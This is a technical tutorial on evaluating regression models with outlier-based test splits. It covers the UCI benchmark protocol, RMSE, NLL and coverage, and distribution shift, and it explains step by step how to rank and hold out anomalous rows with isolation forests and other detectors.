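# Building out-of-distribution test splits for regression by holding out anomalous examples

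## Regression benchmarks and what a random split measures

An outlier split tests a regression model on examples unlike the ones it learned from. The tester ranks every example in a dataset by how unusual it is, holds out the most unusual ones (often a tenth of the dataset), trains the model on the rest, and measures how well it predicts the held-out examples. Most published comparisons instead use a random split, which assigns examples to training and testing by chance. The two procedures can lead to very different conclusions about the same model, especially about whether its uncertainty estimates can be trusted.

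Regression predicts a number from a list of measured properties. A dataset has $N$ examples, each pairing $d$ properties, called the features $x_n$, with a real number, the target $y_n$. In a dataset about concrete, the features are the ingredients and age of a mix and the target is its strength. Because the target is continuous, a prediction can be off by a little or by an enormous amount, which is the main difference from classification, where an answer is right or wrong. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its predictions fit the examples in the training set. A flexible model can fit those examples almost perfectly and still predict badly on others, so the tester scores it on a test set of examples kept out of training.

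### The UCI protocol

Researchers who compare uncertainty estimates for regression rely heavily on about ten datasets, most of them small, from the public repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The usual procedure for using them goes back to *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015), which used them to test a new way of training Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have probability distributions instead of fixed values.

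| Dataset | Examples | Features | Random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 308 | 6 | 20 |
| Boston Housing | 506 | 13 | 20 |
| Energy Efficiency | 768 | 8 | 20 |
| Concrete Strength | 1,030 | 8 | 20 |
| Wine Quality Red | 1,599 | 11 | 20 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 8 | 20 |
| Power Plant | 9,568 | 4 | 20 |
| Naval Propulsion | 11,934 | 16 | 20 |
| Protein Structure | 45,730 | 9 | 5 |
| Year Prediction MSD | 515,345 | 90 | 1 |

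"Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks" splits each dataset at random, with 90% of the examples for training and 10% for testing. It uses twenty such splits for most datasets, five for Protein and one for Year, and reports the average test score with a standard error. Before training, the features and target are rescaled to zero mean and unit variance in the training set. The target's rescaling is undone for prediction, so errors are in the original units. Two of the three methods compared have settings to tune. For those, the paper holds back a fifth of the training data in every split, evaluates 30 configurations on it, and retrains with the best one.

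The protocol is still in use eleven years later. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, compared eight methods on eight of these datasets with 20 random 90/10 splits. Other papers vary the protocol slightly. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses 80/20 splits and warns that its results are not directly comparable to those in other publications, since performance can change a lot from one set of splits to another.

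*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) criticizes the UCI datasets for having only 4 to 16 input features, which is true of every dataset in the table except Year. It also argues that the benchmark steers people towards tiny networks with one layer of 50 units, and that its dominance has "a distorting effect on research". *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) agrees with much of this but warns against dropping UCI without replacing it with other regression problems, because a regression model can be "extraordinarily wrong", while a classifier with a fixed loss per mistake can't.

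That argument is about which data to use. How to split the data is a separate choice, so replacing UCI with bigger datasets does not by itself change the random split.

### RMSE, NLL and coverage

A plain regression network outputs one number per input, the prediction $\mu_n$. Over $m$ test examples, the root mean squared error (RMSE) is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m}(y_n-\mu_n)^2}.$$

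Root mean squared error (RMSE) has the same units as the target. Because it squares errors before averaging them, one large error raises it more than several small errors with the same total.

RMSE takes no account of whether the model gave any warning. For that the network needs a second output, a variance $\sigma_n^2$, and the two outputs together describe a normal (Gaussian) distribution over the values the target might take. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores that distribution by how much probability density it gives to the value that actually turned up:

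$$\text{NLL} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi\sigma_n^2 + \frac{(y_n-\mu_n)^2}{2\sigma_n^2}\right).$$

A lower NLL is better. The first term penalises a large variance, so a model can't score well by predicting a huge variance everywhere. The second term penalises a miss in proportion to how confident the prediction was. With $\sigma = 1$, a miss of 1 gives an NLL of 1.42 and a miss of 5 gives 13.42. With $\sigma = 5$, the miss of 5 gives only 3.03, but the miss of 1 gives 2.55. For any given miss, the variance that minimises the NLL is the square of that miss, so a good NLL requires wide distributions where the errors are large and narrow ones where they are small.

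A density can exceed 1, so NLL can be negative, and several methods score below −6 on Naval Propulsion. Multiplying the target by a constant $c$ shifts every NLL by $\log c$, so NLLs are comparable only within a dataset. Some papers report the log-likelihood instead, which has the opposite sign. Hernández-Lobato and Adams, for example, report −2.574 for probabilistic backpropagation on Boston, which is an NLL of 2.57. *Reliable Neural Networks for Regression Uncertainty Estimation* (Tohme, Vanslette and Youcef-Toumi, 2021) lists it as 3.57 in its comparison table, presumably a copying error.

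The same predictions can score very differently on RMSE and NLL. In the results of Thompson and colleagues, the methods CovProp and MC-dropout have the same RMSE on Yacht, 1.24, but NLLs of 0.62 and 1.62. Deep ensembles, which combine the predicted means and variances of networks trained from different random starts, had the best average NLL rank of the eight methods. On Wine, their RMSE of 0.64 was about the same as nearly every other method's, but their NLL was 1.58 when no other method was above 1.00. The standard error on that NLL was 0.46, so a handful of splits with confident and badly wrong predictions probably account for most of the high NLL.

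Scores for the same method also vary between papers. Tohme and colleagues list deep ensembles at 1.38 on Energy, taken from the original publication. Thompson and colleagues got 0.38 under the same 90/10, twenty-repeat protocol, but with an extra hidden layer in the networks. This 1.0 difference is larger than many of the gaps between rival methods in either table, so a builder comparing two methods has to run both.

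Many users want an interval and not a density. A prediction interval is a range $[L(x), U(x)]$ that should contain the target with a chosen probability, say 90%. From a Gaussian prediction one gets it as $\mu \pm 1.64\,\sigma$. Coverage is the share of test targets that fall inside their intervals:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\{L(x_n)\le y_n\le U(x_n)\}.$$

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, call prediction intervals perfectly calibrated when their coverage equals the intended probability. If coverage is lower, the model is overconfident. Tohme and colleagues found this on the Energy dataset when they trained five networks on squared error alone and used the spread of their predictions as the variance. Intervals meant to contain 40% of the test targets contained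 about 10%. Coverage needs to be reported with interval width, because an interval from minus infinity to infinity covers every target but is useless.

### Noise, ignorance and two kinds of shift

Aleatoric uncertainty in a prediction comes from noise in the process that generates the data. For example, two concrete specimens from the same recipe break under different loads, and testing another thousand won't change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data from the relevant part of the input space reduces it.

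A deep ensemble gives a rough estimate of each. If $M$ networks predict means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$ for the same input, and $\hat\mu$ is the average of the means, the combined variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-\hat\mu)^2.$$

The first sum is the average noise the networks predict, the aleatoric part. The second measures how much the networks disagree, a proxy for the epistemic part. Where training data are dense, the networks learn much the same thing, so the second sum is small. It should grow where data are sparse or absent, though it may not grow enough.

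A method can get epistemic uncertainty wrong and still look fine where there are training data. Thompson and colleagues showed this with a toy problem that had 30 training pairs from a noisy sine curve and none for $x$ between −1 and 1. They computed one trained network's predictive distribution with three approximations and compared each with a reference from heavy random sampling. All three closely matched the reference where there were training data, but two underestimated the uncertainty inside the gap. A random split of those 30 pairs would have put no test points in the gap.

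Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are data from a distribution other than the one behind the training set. Write $P_S$ for the distribution of the data the model learned from and $P_T$ for the distribution it meets in use. Covariate shift, as Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, define it, means that the inputs change while the relation of target to input stays put:

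$$P_S(X)\ne P_T(X),\qquad P_S(Y\mid X)=P_T(Y\mid X).$$

Conditional shift means that the relation between inputs and target changes, $P_S(Y\mid X)\ne P_T(Y\mid X)$. Suppose a model predicts a wine's quality grade from chemical measurements. If a merchant starts sending in much more acidic wines, that is covariate shift. It is conditional shift if a stricter panel takes over and gives the same wine a lower grade. The two need different remedies. Under covariate shift the old relation still holds, but the model may never have learned it in the region where the new inputs lie. Under conditional shift even a model that learned the old relation perfectly gives wrong answers, and the inputs may look entirely normal. Both shifts can occur at once in real deployments.

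### Why a random split understates the risk from unusual inputs

A random split shuffles the rows of a dataset and holds out some of them, such as the last tenth, for testing. Every row has the same chance of landing in the test set, regardless of its features or target. Statisticians call training and test points exchangeable when reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. As Lawal and colleagues point out, a random split makes them exchangeable by construction. This holds however the rows were collected. If they all come from one laboratory in one summer, so do the test rows.

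The test score from a random split estimates a model's error on new data from the same distribution. Lawal and colleagues conclude that a random-split comparison measures calibration in distribution and leaves its reliability outside that distribution unknown, so they built a benchmark with three levels of shift. Tohme and colleagues likewise describe average test error as a measure of a model's performance on new in-distribution data, and then try an outlier split on the UCI datasets.

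Using a random split to test the coverage of conformal prediction methods is close to circular. These methods take a trained model's errors on some held-back examples and set the width of its prediction intervals from the quantiles of those errors. A theorem guarantees that the intervals contain at least the intended share of new targets on average, as long as the held-back and new examples are exchangeable. A random split makes them exchangeable, so good coverage confirms the theorem and the absence of a serious bug in the code, but doesn't show what happens when the inputs change.

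Averaging is where the risk gets lost. Suppose a share $p$ of the examples are anomalous, the model's average error on ordinary examples is $e_{\text{in}}$, and its average error on anomalous ones is $e_{\text{out}}$. Then the overall error is

$$E = (1-p)\,e_{\text{in}} + p\,e_{\text{out}}.$$

Let the two errors be 1 and 5. With 10% anomalous examples in the dataset, a random split reports about 1.4, which looks healthy. If half of the inputs in deployment are of the anomalous kind, the error there is 3.0. The model is the same in both cases, and so is its weakness; only the mix has changed. (The formula works for scores that average over examples, such as squared error or NLL. RMSE takes the root at the end, so group RMSEs of 1 and 5 combine to 1.84 at a 10% share and 3.61 at a 50% share.)

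The share of anomalous examples can also change which model ranks first. Suppose a second model has an error of 1.3 on ordinary examples and 3 on anomalous ones. When 10% of the inputs are anomalous, its overall error is 1.47, worse than the first model's 1.4. At 50%, its error is 2.15, much better than the first model's 3.0. The two models tie at about 13%, so a small increase from 10% is enough to reverse the ranking. Anyone who picks a model from random-split results is picking the one that does best at the benchmark's value of $p$, usually without knowing that value.

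Tuning also favors ordinary examples. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), a benchmark of 21 regression methods, follows the common practice of training each candidate configuration on a random 80% of the training sample and choosing between them by Gaussian NLL on the remaining 20%. Ordinary examples dominate that 20% too, so the selected settings are mostly the ones that suit them.

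Besides the averaging, the $e_{\text{out}}$ that goes into a random-split score is itself too low as a forecast for new kinds of input. Unusual examples often come in small groups, such as three hulls of the same odd shape. Under a 90/10 random split, if one of those three lands in the test set, the chance that both of the others land there with it is only about 1%. The other 99% of the time at least one close relative is in the training set and the model has had the chance to learn from it. A strange hull that turns up in deployment may have no relative there at all. (An example with no near neighbour anywhere in the dataset escapes this problem: the random split does test it cold, on the rare occasions when it tests it.)

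When a dataset is small, a random test set contains few anomalous examples. The Yacht dataset has 308 rows, so a 10% test set holds about 31. On average, about three of those belong to the most anomalous tenth of the dataset, and around one test set in thirty has none. Three examples are too few to say much about how a model behaves on unusual yachts. Repeating the split twenty times adds limited evidence, because the repeats draw on the same 31 anomalous rows and any two training sets share about nine tenths of their rows.

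The small number of anomalous rows in each test set makes the score noisy but doesn't bias it. Still, if a model fails catastrophically on one of the 308 rows, nine in ten test sets will miss that row and make the model look better than it should. Even with twenty repeats, there is a 12% chance that no test set includes it. Protein has enough anomalous rows to avoid this problem, with about 457 from the most anomalous tenth in each test set, but averaging and close relatives in the training set are still problems there.

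### When the random split is the right test

A random split gives an unbiased estimate of how well the model does on further draws from the same source. If anything, the estimate is slightly pessimistic, because the final model can train on all the data rather than 90% of it. If 10% of deployment inputs are anomalous, and of the kinds already in the dataset, then the random split's 1.4 is the right error to expect, and an error of 5 from an outlier split would greatly overstate the average. If deployment inputs are less anomalous than the benchmark's, even the random split overstates the error.

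This reply is correct, and it considerably narrows the criticism. A random split understates risk only if deployment inputs differ from the dataset in ways that increase the model's error. Whether they do depends on the deployment, so rearranging the dataset cannot establish it.

In the image-regression benchmark of Gustafsson and colleagues, all ten methods were well calibrated on datasets without a distribution shift, and all became highly overconfident on many of the datasets with one. In one of the shifted datasets, the task is to count the cells in a picture, and the training pictures have between 50 and 150 cells while the test pictures have between 1 and 200. These results show that good calibration in distribution can fail to carry over to shifted data. They can't show how common such shifts are, because Gustafsson and colleagues chose or built the datasets to contain them.

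An older study of language tasks addresses the question more directly because it uses newly collected data. *We Need To Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares scores from random splits with scores on new samples from similar sources, such as articles from another newspaper or tweets from a later day. Any user would expect a decent system to work on these samples. The study covers seven tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, emoji prediction and translation quality estimation, and random splits overestimated performance on the new samples in all seven. The gap was largest for detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. On that task, the system made about 80% fewer errors than random guessing under random splits, but only 45% fewer on new samples.

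They also tried harder splits of the original data. One put the longest sentences, about a tenth of the total, in the test set. Another, which they called adversarial, picked a random example and used its nearest neighbours as the test set, to push the training and test distributions apart. The mean squared difference from the new-sample scores was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for sentence-length splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits. The harder splits were clearly closer, though the swapped-words task alone accounts for more than half of each figure. Even the adversarial splits overestimated performance on the new samples for four of the seven tasks and underestimated it for the other three, so a score from a difficult split is not a reliable forecast.

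The new sample also changed how models ranked. Removing one layer from the part-of-speech tagger lowered its score under random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but on the new sample the tagger scored higher without that layer (0.930) than with it (0.927).

Søgaard and colleagues recommended collecting several independent test sets or, if that is not feasible, using several biased splits rather than several random ones. They also argued that their results are evidence against covariate shift as a full explanation of why new data is harder, because even the worst-case selection from the old data was often easier than the new data. Only one of their seven tasks, translation quality, was scored as a regression, and none used a small set of tabular features. The findings make it more plausible that regression benchmarks also overstate model performance, but they don't show by how much.

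Opinion has since become less prescriptive. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024, three quarters of them from the main archive of language-processing research, and groups their complaints into 22 concerns. On random versus adversarial testing, it reports that random splits can give optimistic estimates and represent deployment poorly, and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation, with "no one right answer". Søgaard is an author of both papers, so the review is not an independent check on the earlier result, but it draws on a much wider literature.

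Following that advice for a regression test means writing down the test's purpose before splitting the data. A team that will retrain every month on data from the same machines may want a random split. A team whose model will be used on new machines needs to hold out some machines for testing, or at least some anomalous examples. Little in the publication process forces researchers to state this choice. Dhar and colleagues reviewed the author checklists of two major venues, the Association for Computational Linguistics and the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They found that both include items on the details of the training and test split, but neither has one on whether random or adversarial test data suit the claim. An author can therefore satisfy both checklists on this point by reporting a random 90/10 split repeated 20 times.

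## How to build the split, step by step

An outlier split takes very little code. Most of the work lies in a handful of choices that a random split doesn't require, and each of them changes which rows end up in the test set. For the Concrete dataset, with 1,030 rows and 8 features, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Remove duplicate rows and deal with recording errors. (The counts below assume that all 1,030 rows survive.)
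2. Scale the features, if the anomaly detector needs it.
3. Compute an anomaly score for every row from its features.
4. Rank the rows by score.
5. Hold out the 103 most anomalous rows as the out-of-distribution test set, which leaves 927 inliers.
6. Divide the inliers at random into 741 training rows, 93 validation rows and 93 in-distribution test rows.
7. Fit all scaling for the regression model on the 741 training rows and apply it unchanged to the other sets.
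8. Save the row indices of all four sets.

Tohme and colleagues skip step 6 and train on all the inliers. The 80/10/10 division comes from *A fully GPU-based workflow for building physics emulators of hypersonic flows* (2026), which trains neural networks to approximate slow simulations of air flow through scramjets, a type of jet engine for hypersonic flight. It starts from 7,081 simulated engines, holds out the 10% with the most anomalous design parameters, and divides the rest at random.

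The 93-row in-distribution test set provides a baseline for the out-of-distribution error. In the scramjet experiments, the most accurate network had a pressure error of 2.14% on ordinary test engines and 3.13% on the held-out anomalous ones. From the 3.13% alone, we couldn't tell whether the network is less accurate on unusual engines or equally inaccurate on all engines.

Published random-split scores are a poor substitute for testing one trained model on both the random and outlier test sets, because too much besides the split differs. Tohme and colleagues took their random-split scores for deep ensembles from another paper but trained the ensembles themselves for the outlier split. They also changed their own method's training settings for the outlier split, using a different optimiser, half the batch size and ten times the learning rate. Any gap between their two tables therefore mixes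 the effects of the split and the training settings.

### Duplicates and recording errors

Rows with identical features get identical anomaly scores, so copies nearly always fall on the same side of the cut-off. However, the random division in step 6 splits copies of ordinary rows between the training and in-distribution test sets. The model is then tested on rows it has memorised, which improves its in-distribution score but not its out-of-distribution score, and makes the gap between them look larger than it is.

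Copies can also hide anomalies from the detector. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) proposes a detector that scores points by distances along a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines connecting all of them. On a mammography dataset, many of the anomalies nearly coincided, and the tiny distances between them made the group look like a dense, normal region. The detector's AUC, the chance that a random labelled anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal point, was 0.836 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Building a hundred small trees from four random points each broke the group apart and raised the AUC to 0.914.

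The tester should keep repeated rows that are replicates, such as concrete specimens with the same recipe and age but different strengths, because they are evidence of aleatoric noise. Replicates should move as a group, so that one doesn't end up in the training set and another in a test set.

Recording errors are more dangerous here than in a random split. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, cite Hawkins's definition of an outlier as an observation so different from the rest that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. A value with a misplaced decimal point fits this definition. A random 90/10 split puts a row with such an error in the test set one time in ten, while a good anomaly detector puts it there every time. A single row with an absurd value can then dominate the average NLL.

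Somebody has to read the top of the ranking before training any model. For Concrete, this means checking 103 rows for negative amounts, impossible totals, and values that differ from the original publication, which takes perhaps an hour. Only rows with an identifiable error should be removed. If the tester also deletes rows because they look strange, the test loses the anomalous examples it is meant to contain. These decisions should be final before anyone sees a prediction, because it is very tempting to dismiss the row with the worst error as a typo.

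### How an isolation forest scores a row

An isolation forest cuts the data at random until every row stands alone, and counts the cuts. Unusual rows need fewer. To build one tree, the algorithm

- draws a random subsample of $n$ rows, usually 256;
- picks one feature at random;
- picks a cut point at random, uniformly between that feature's smallest and largest values in the subsample;
- sends rows at or below the cut point to the left and the others to the right;
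- repeats the last three steps within each group until the group has one row or only identical rows, or the tree reaches a depth limit.

The path length $h(x)$ is the number of cuts between the top of the tree and the group where row $x$ ends up. Rows outside the subsample follow the same cuts down, so they also get a path length. Where the depth limit leaves several rows in one group, implementations add an estimate of the cuts still needed to separate them. A forest usually has 100 trees or more, and the mean path length over all of them estimates $E[h(x)]$.

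Suppose a single feature has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The first cut falls uniformly at random between 1 and 20, a range of 19. Any cut between 4 and 20 isolates 20, so the first cut isolates it with probability 16/19, or 84%. Isolating 1 requires a cut between 1 and 2, which has probability 1/19, or about 5%.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, worked out the exact expected path length for one feature, when each tree uses all the data and has no depth limit. Write $g_k$ for the gap between the value $x_k$ and the next value in the direction of $x_i$. The expected path length of $x_i$ is then

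$$\bar h(x_i)=\sum_{k\ne i}\frac{g_k}{|x_k-x_i|}.$$

Each term is the width of a gap between two neighbouring values divided by the distance from $x_i$ to the far end of that gap. The formula sums these terms over the gaps on both sides of $x_i$. For the five values above, it gives 1.17 cuts for 20, 2.68 for 1, 2.83 for 4, 3.39 for 2 and 3.44 for 3.

The standard anomaly score rescales the mean path length so that it doesn't depend on the size of the subsample:

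$$s(x)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2H(n-1)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

where $H(m)=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$ is the harmonic number. The quantity $c(n)$ is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree, a standard result from computer science that serves here as the typical path length. A row with a path of exactly that length scores 0.5, and shorter paths push the score towards 1. With $n=256$, $c$ is about 10.25, so a mean path of 4 scores about 0.76 and a mean path of 12 scores about 0.44.

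The rescaling doesn't affect the split, since ranking by score and ranking by path length give the same order, but the sign of the score does. Some software returns lower values for more anomalous rows, which is why the scramjet researchers held out the engines with the lowest values. Sorting the wrong way holds out the most ordinary tenth of the dataset without raising an error. If the held-out set doesn't contain the extreme values of several features, something has probably gone wrong.

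### Edges, groups and axis-parallel cuts

In the five-value example, 1 was the second most anomalous value because it sits at the end of the row, even though it is as close to its neighbour as 2 is to 3. The effect is much clearer with 101 evenly spaced values, none of which is anomalous. By the formula, each end value has an expected path length of 5.19 and a score of 0.65, compared with 9.00 and 0.48 for the middle value.

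Other detectors have edge effects too, but these effects can be more local. If the score is the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours, only the five outermost values at each end of that evenly spaced row look unusual, whereas an isolation forest's scores keep falling from each end to the middle.

Zheng and colleagues compared the two approaches on a lone point, again with one feature. If the point lies beyond the edge of the data, the gap that guarantees an isolation forest will detect it depends on how unevenly the normal points are spaced, not directly on how many there are. If the point lies between two clusters, the gap it needs on each side grows with the square root of the number of normal points, so four times as many normal points with equally uneven spacing require a gap about twice as wide.

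An isolation forest is therefore good at finding rows beyond the edges of the data but relatively poor at finding rows in sparse regions in the middle, so the split mostly tests extrapolation. A model that is badly overconfident in an interior gap, as two of the approximations Thompson and colleagues tested were, might still do well on it.

Groups of similar anomalies are also hard to isolate. The distance at which the forest detects a whole group at the edge of the data grows with the square of the group's size, so a tight group of unusual mixes may stay in the training set while a less extreme, isolated mix goes to the test set. Subsampling helps by thinning these groups. Each tree uses 256 of Concrete's 1,030 rows, or about a quarter, so a group of four near-identical mixes contributes about one row per tree on average.

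All of these proofs are for one feature. Zheng and colleagues showed that the formula already fails with two. For four points almost on a line, adding up the two sides separately gives an expected path length of 744/288, but the true value is 745/288. This small difference rules out a simple extension, and they doubt that a general formula exists. So the theory explains the preference for edges but not how the features combine.

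Each cut in an isolation forest uses one feature, so on a plot of two features every cut is parallel to an axis. When Szalai and Horváth mapped the anomaly scores over such a plot, the isolation forest's map had artefacts parallel to the axes. A location directly above a cluster shares the cluster's horizontal values, so only cuts on the vertical feature can separate the two, whereas cuts on either feature can separate a location diagonally away from the cluster.

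This matters more as the number of features grows. If a row has the value 20 from the earlier example on one of eight features and middling values on the other seven, the first cut must use that one feature to isolate it, so the probability of isolation is $\tfrac18\times\tfrac{16}{19}$, or 11%. For a row with the value 20 on all eight features, the probability is 84%. The held-out set will therefore contain many rows that are extreme on several features at once. These are the wrong anomalies to test on if the likely problem in deployment is a single faulty sensor or unfamiliar ingredient. A variant called extended isolation forest reduces the dependence on the axes by using sloping cuts.

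### Choosing a detector

No dataset comes with a correct list of its anomalies, so the choice of detector is part of the definition of the test. Zheng and colleagues point out that people may reasonably disagree about which rows are anomalous, and that there is no loss function to settle the disagreement.

| Detector | What it measures | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts needed to isolate a row | Fast; few settings; needs no scaling | Random; favours edges and corners |
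| Nearest-neighbour distance | Average distance to the $k$ nearest rows | Simple; deterministic; finds interior gaps | Needs scaling and a choice of $k$; misses groups larger than $k$ |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density around a row, relative to the density around its neighbours | Copes with dense and sparse clusters in one dataset | Same as for nearest neighbours; often weak with default settings |
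| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the mean, adjusted for spread and correlation | Deterministic; finds unusual combinations | Assumes one elliptical cloud of data |
| Density estimate | Estimated probability density at the row | Closest to the everyday meaning of "rare" | Unreliable with many features and few rows |

Szalai and Horváth tested several of these methods on artificial data. When the anomalies formed a ring around a dense cluster, with a sparser cluster elsewhere, LOF had an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.961 for the isolation forest and 0.846 for nearest neighbours. When the anomalies formed one tight group, the isolation forest scored 0.956, but LOF fell to 0.365 and nearest neighbours to 0.002. An AUC of 0.002 means the method ranked almost every anomaly as more normal than the normal points.

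They also ran the detectors on ADBench, a large collection of real datasets with labelled anomalies. On the smaller datasets, the isolation forest had the highest mean AUC, 0.756. Nearest neighbours (0.748) and LOF (0.648) ranked some way below it. On individual datasets, either the isolation forest or nearest neighbours could be much better than the other. Nearest neighbours scored 0.901 on a dataset of letters, compared with 0.636 for the isolation forest, while on one called musk the isolation forest scored 1.000 and nearest neighbours 0.756. They ran all the established methods with default settings, which may have hurt LOF in particular.

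These results deserve only moderate weight, because they measure how well a detector recovers labelled anomalies, and an outlier split has no such labels. Isolation forest is a sensible default mainly because it avoids the worst failures and makes results easier to compare with earlier ones. Speed can also matter. Diers and Pigorsch note that isolation forest's running time grows linearly with dataset size, a major advantage over nearest-neighbour methods, though for Concrete any of the detectors finishes almost immediately.

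A quick check is to rank the rows with a second detector of a different type and count how many of the top-ranked rows overlap. Two unrelated rankings of Concrete would share about 10 of their top 103 rows by chance. If the isolation forest and the Mahalanobis distance share 80, the choice between them probably won't change the conclusion, but if they share only 30, the tester should run the whole test with both. Testers who compare uncertainty methods have another reason to use both, since a distance-based detector may favour methods that also rely on distances.

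### Which columns to score, and on what scale

Tohme and colleagues look for outliers in the feature space, and the scramjet researchers score only the design parameters. The best argument for leaving out the target is that a deployed model doesn't have it, so whatever makes a new input unfamiliar has to be visible in its features. Including the target would catch rows with ordinary features and surprising outcomes, but many of those are noisy measurements, and selecting them biases the test. Someone who wants to test extreme outcomes, such as the strongest concretes, can rank rows by the target and report that they did.

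An isolation forest needs no scaling. It places each cut uniformly at random between a feature's smallest and largest values, so changing kilograms to grams doesn't change the probabilities. Taking logarithms does, because it changes the relative widths of the gaps between values. Detectors based on ordinary distances depend heavily on scale. A cubic metre of concrete contains hundreds of kilograms of cement and only a few of some additives, so without scaling the additives would hardly affect the distances.

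The usual scaling subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but outliers inflate both. Szalai and Horváth instead subtract the median and divide by the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median), computed after removing duplicates. This can fail on recipes. If more than half of the mixes lack an ingredient, its median absolute deviation is zero, and the tester has to use another measure of spread for that column.

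You can scale the detector's inputs using all 1,030 rows, because this scaling only helps define the test split. The regression model never uses the scaled values.

Correlated features can cause two problems for an isolation forest. If a dataset records the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, the forest splits on temperature twice as often as it should, so one of the columns should be dropped. The forest may also need many cuts to separate a point whose values are ordinary individually but unusual together. For example, if two features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the point (1.5, 1.5) has a Mahalanobis distance of only 1.5, while (1.5, −1.5) has a distance of 9.5. A concrete mix with a fairly large amount of water and fairly little cement could be a point of this kind, so a tester who knows that a ratio matters can add it as a column for the detector.

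Categorical features can dominate the anomaly ranking. The common encoding gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, so seven numerical features and one categorical feature with 20 values make 27 columns, 20 of them from the categorical feature. About 74% of first cuts then separate one category from the rest, and the ranking mostly reflects which categories are rare. Numbering the categories from 1 to 20 avoids this but imposes an artificial order. Often the cleanest solution is to leave the categorical feature out of the scoring and check afterwards how the held-out rows are spread over its values.

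Irrelevant columns also influence the ranking. The detector has no information about which columns affect the target, so a batch number counts as much as the amount of cement. A row that is unusual only in its batch number is no harder to predict, so including it makes the test easier.

### Where to cut, and what the model may use

Holding out 10% of the rows is a convention that Tohme and colleagues give as an example, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer it. For Concrete, 5% gives 52 test rows, 10% gives 103 and 20% gives 206. A smaller fraction limits the test set to the most extreme rows but makes the score noisier, and on the small Yacht dataset 5% would leave only 15 test rows. A larger fraction makes the score more stable but adds rows that are barely unusual. It also leaves fewer rows for training, so the model gets worse for a reason unrelated to the shift.

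Plotting the sorted scores helps in choosing a cut-off. Sometimes the scores drop sharply after the first few dozen rows, and a cut at the drop is easier to defend than a round number. Often they decline smoothly. Any cut-off is then arbitrary, and the most anomalous tenth of the rows may include no real outliers.

If the dataset is large enough, you can hold out 20%, train once, and report the results in three bands: the most anomalous 5%, the next 5%, and the remaining 10%. Because the same trained model is tested on every band, differences between bands can't come from the size of the training set. A steady rise in error from the least to the most anomalous band is much better evidence of sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs than one average over all 206 held-out rows.

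The procedure above also leaves fewer rows for training than the usual protocol, which affects comparisons between the two. On Concrete, a random 90/10 split leaves 927 training rows, while this procedure leaves 741. After tuning, the tester can retrain the chosen configuration on the training and validation rows together, which raises the total to 834.

All tuning should use the inlier validation rows. If the held-out rows are also used to choose the model, they no longer test it on unfamiliar data. This rule puts some methods at a disadvantage. Tohme and colleagues propose a training loss with a tolerance $\epsilon$, the distance within which a prediction counts as agreeing with the target. They say a larger $\epsilon$ widens the predicted distributions, which worsens the NLL on ordinary examples and improves it on outliers. Tuning on inliers will tend to select a small $\epsilon$ and lose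 some of the improvement on outliers. That seems fair, since a team with no unusual examples to tune on would end up with the same setting. A team that does have some could set aside the second-most anomalous tenth as an extra validation set, but it should report this, because methods tuned this way have an advantage.

Step 7 is easy to get wrong because ordinary preprocessing code often scales the full dataset first. This mistake does more harm than usual in an outlier split, because the held-out rows contain many of the extreme values, which then determine the scale of the model's inputs. If the scaling is fitted on training rows only, a held-out feature might be eight standard deviations from the mean, and the model should be tested on values like that.

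Scaling the target can cause a subtler failure. In their random-split experiments, Tohme and colleagues rescaled the targets to run from 0 to 1 in the training set and passed the predicted mean through a sigmoid, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. Such a network can't predict a strength above that of the strongest training specimen. This rarely matters on a random split, but on an outlier split some of the held-out mixes may be stronger than anything in training. An output without bounds is safer because it avoids errors that come from the design of the output layer rather than from anything the network failed to learn.

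### Repeats and error bars

Repeating an outlier split twenty times on the same data produces practically the same test set each time, because the ranking is almost deterministic. The usual mean and standard error over twenty different random splits therefore have no direct counterpart here, and Tohme and colleagues report their outlier results without error bars. On the Kin8nm dataset, for example, their method has an NLL of −0.87 and deep ensembles have −0.85, but readers can't tell from these two numbers whether the difference is meaningful.

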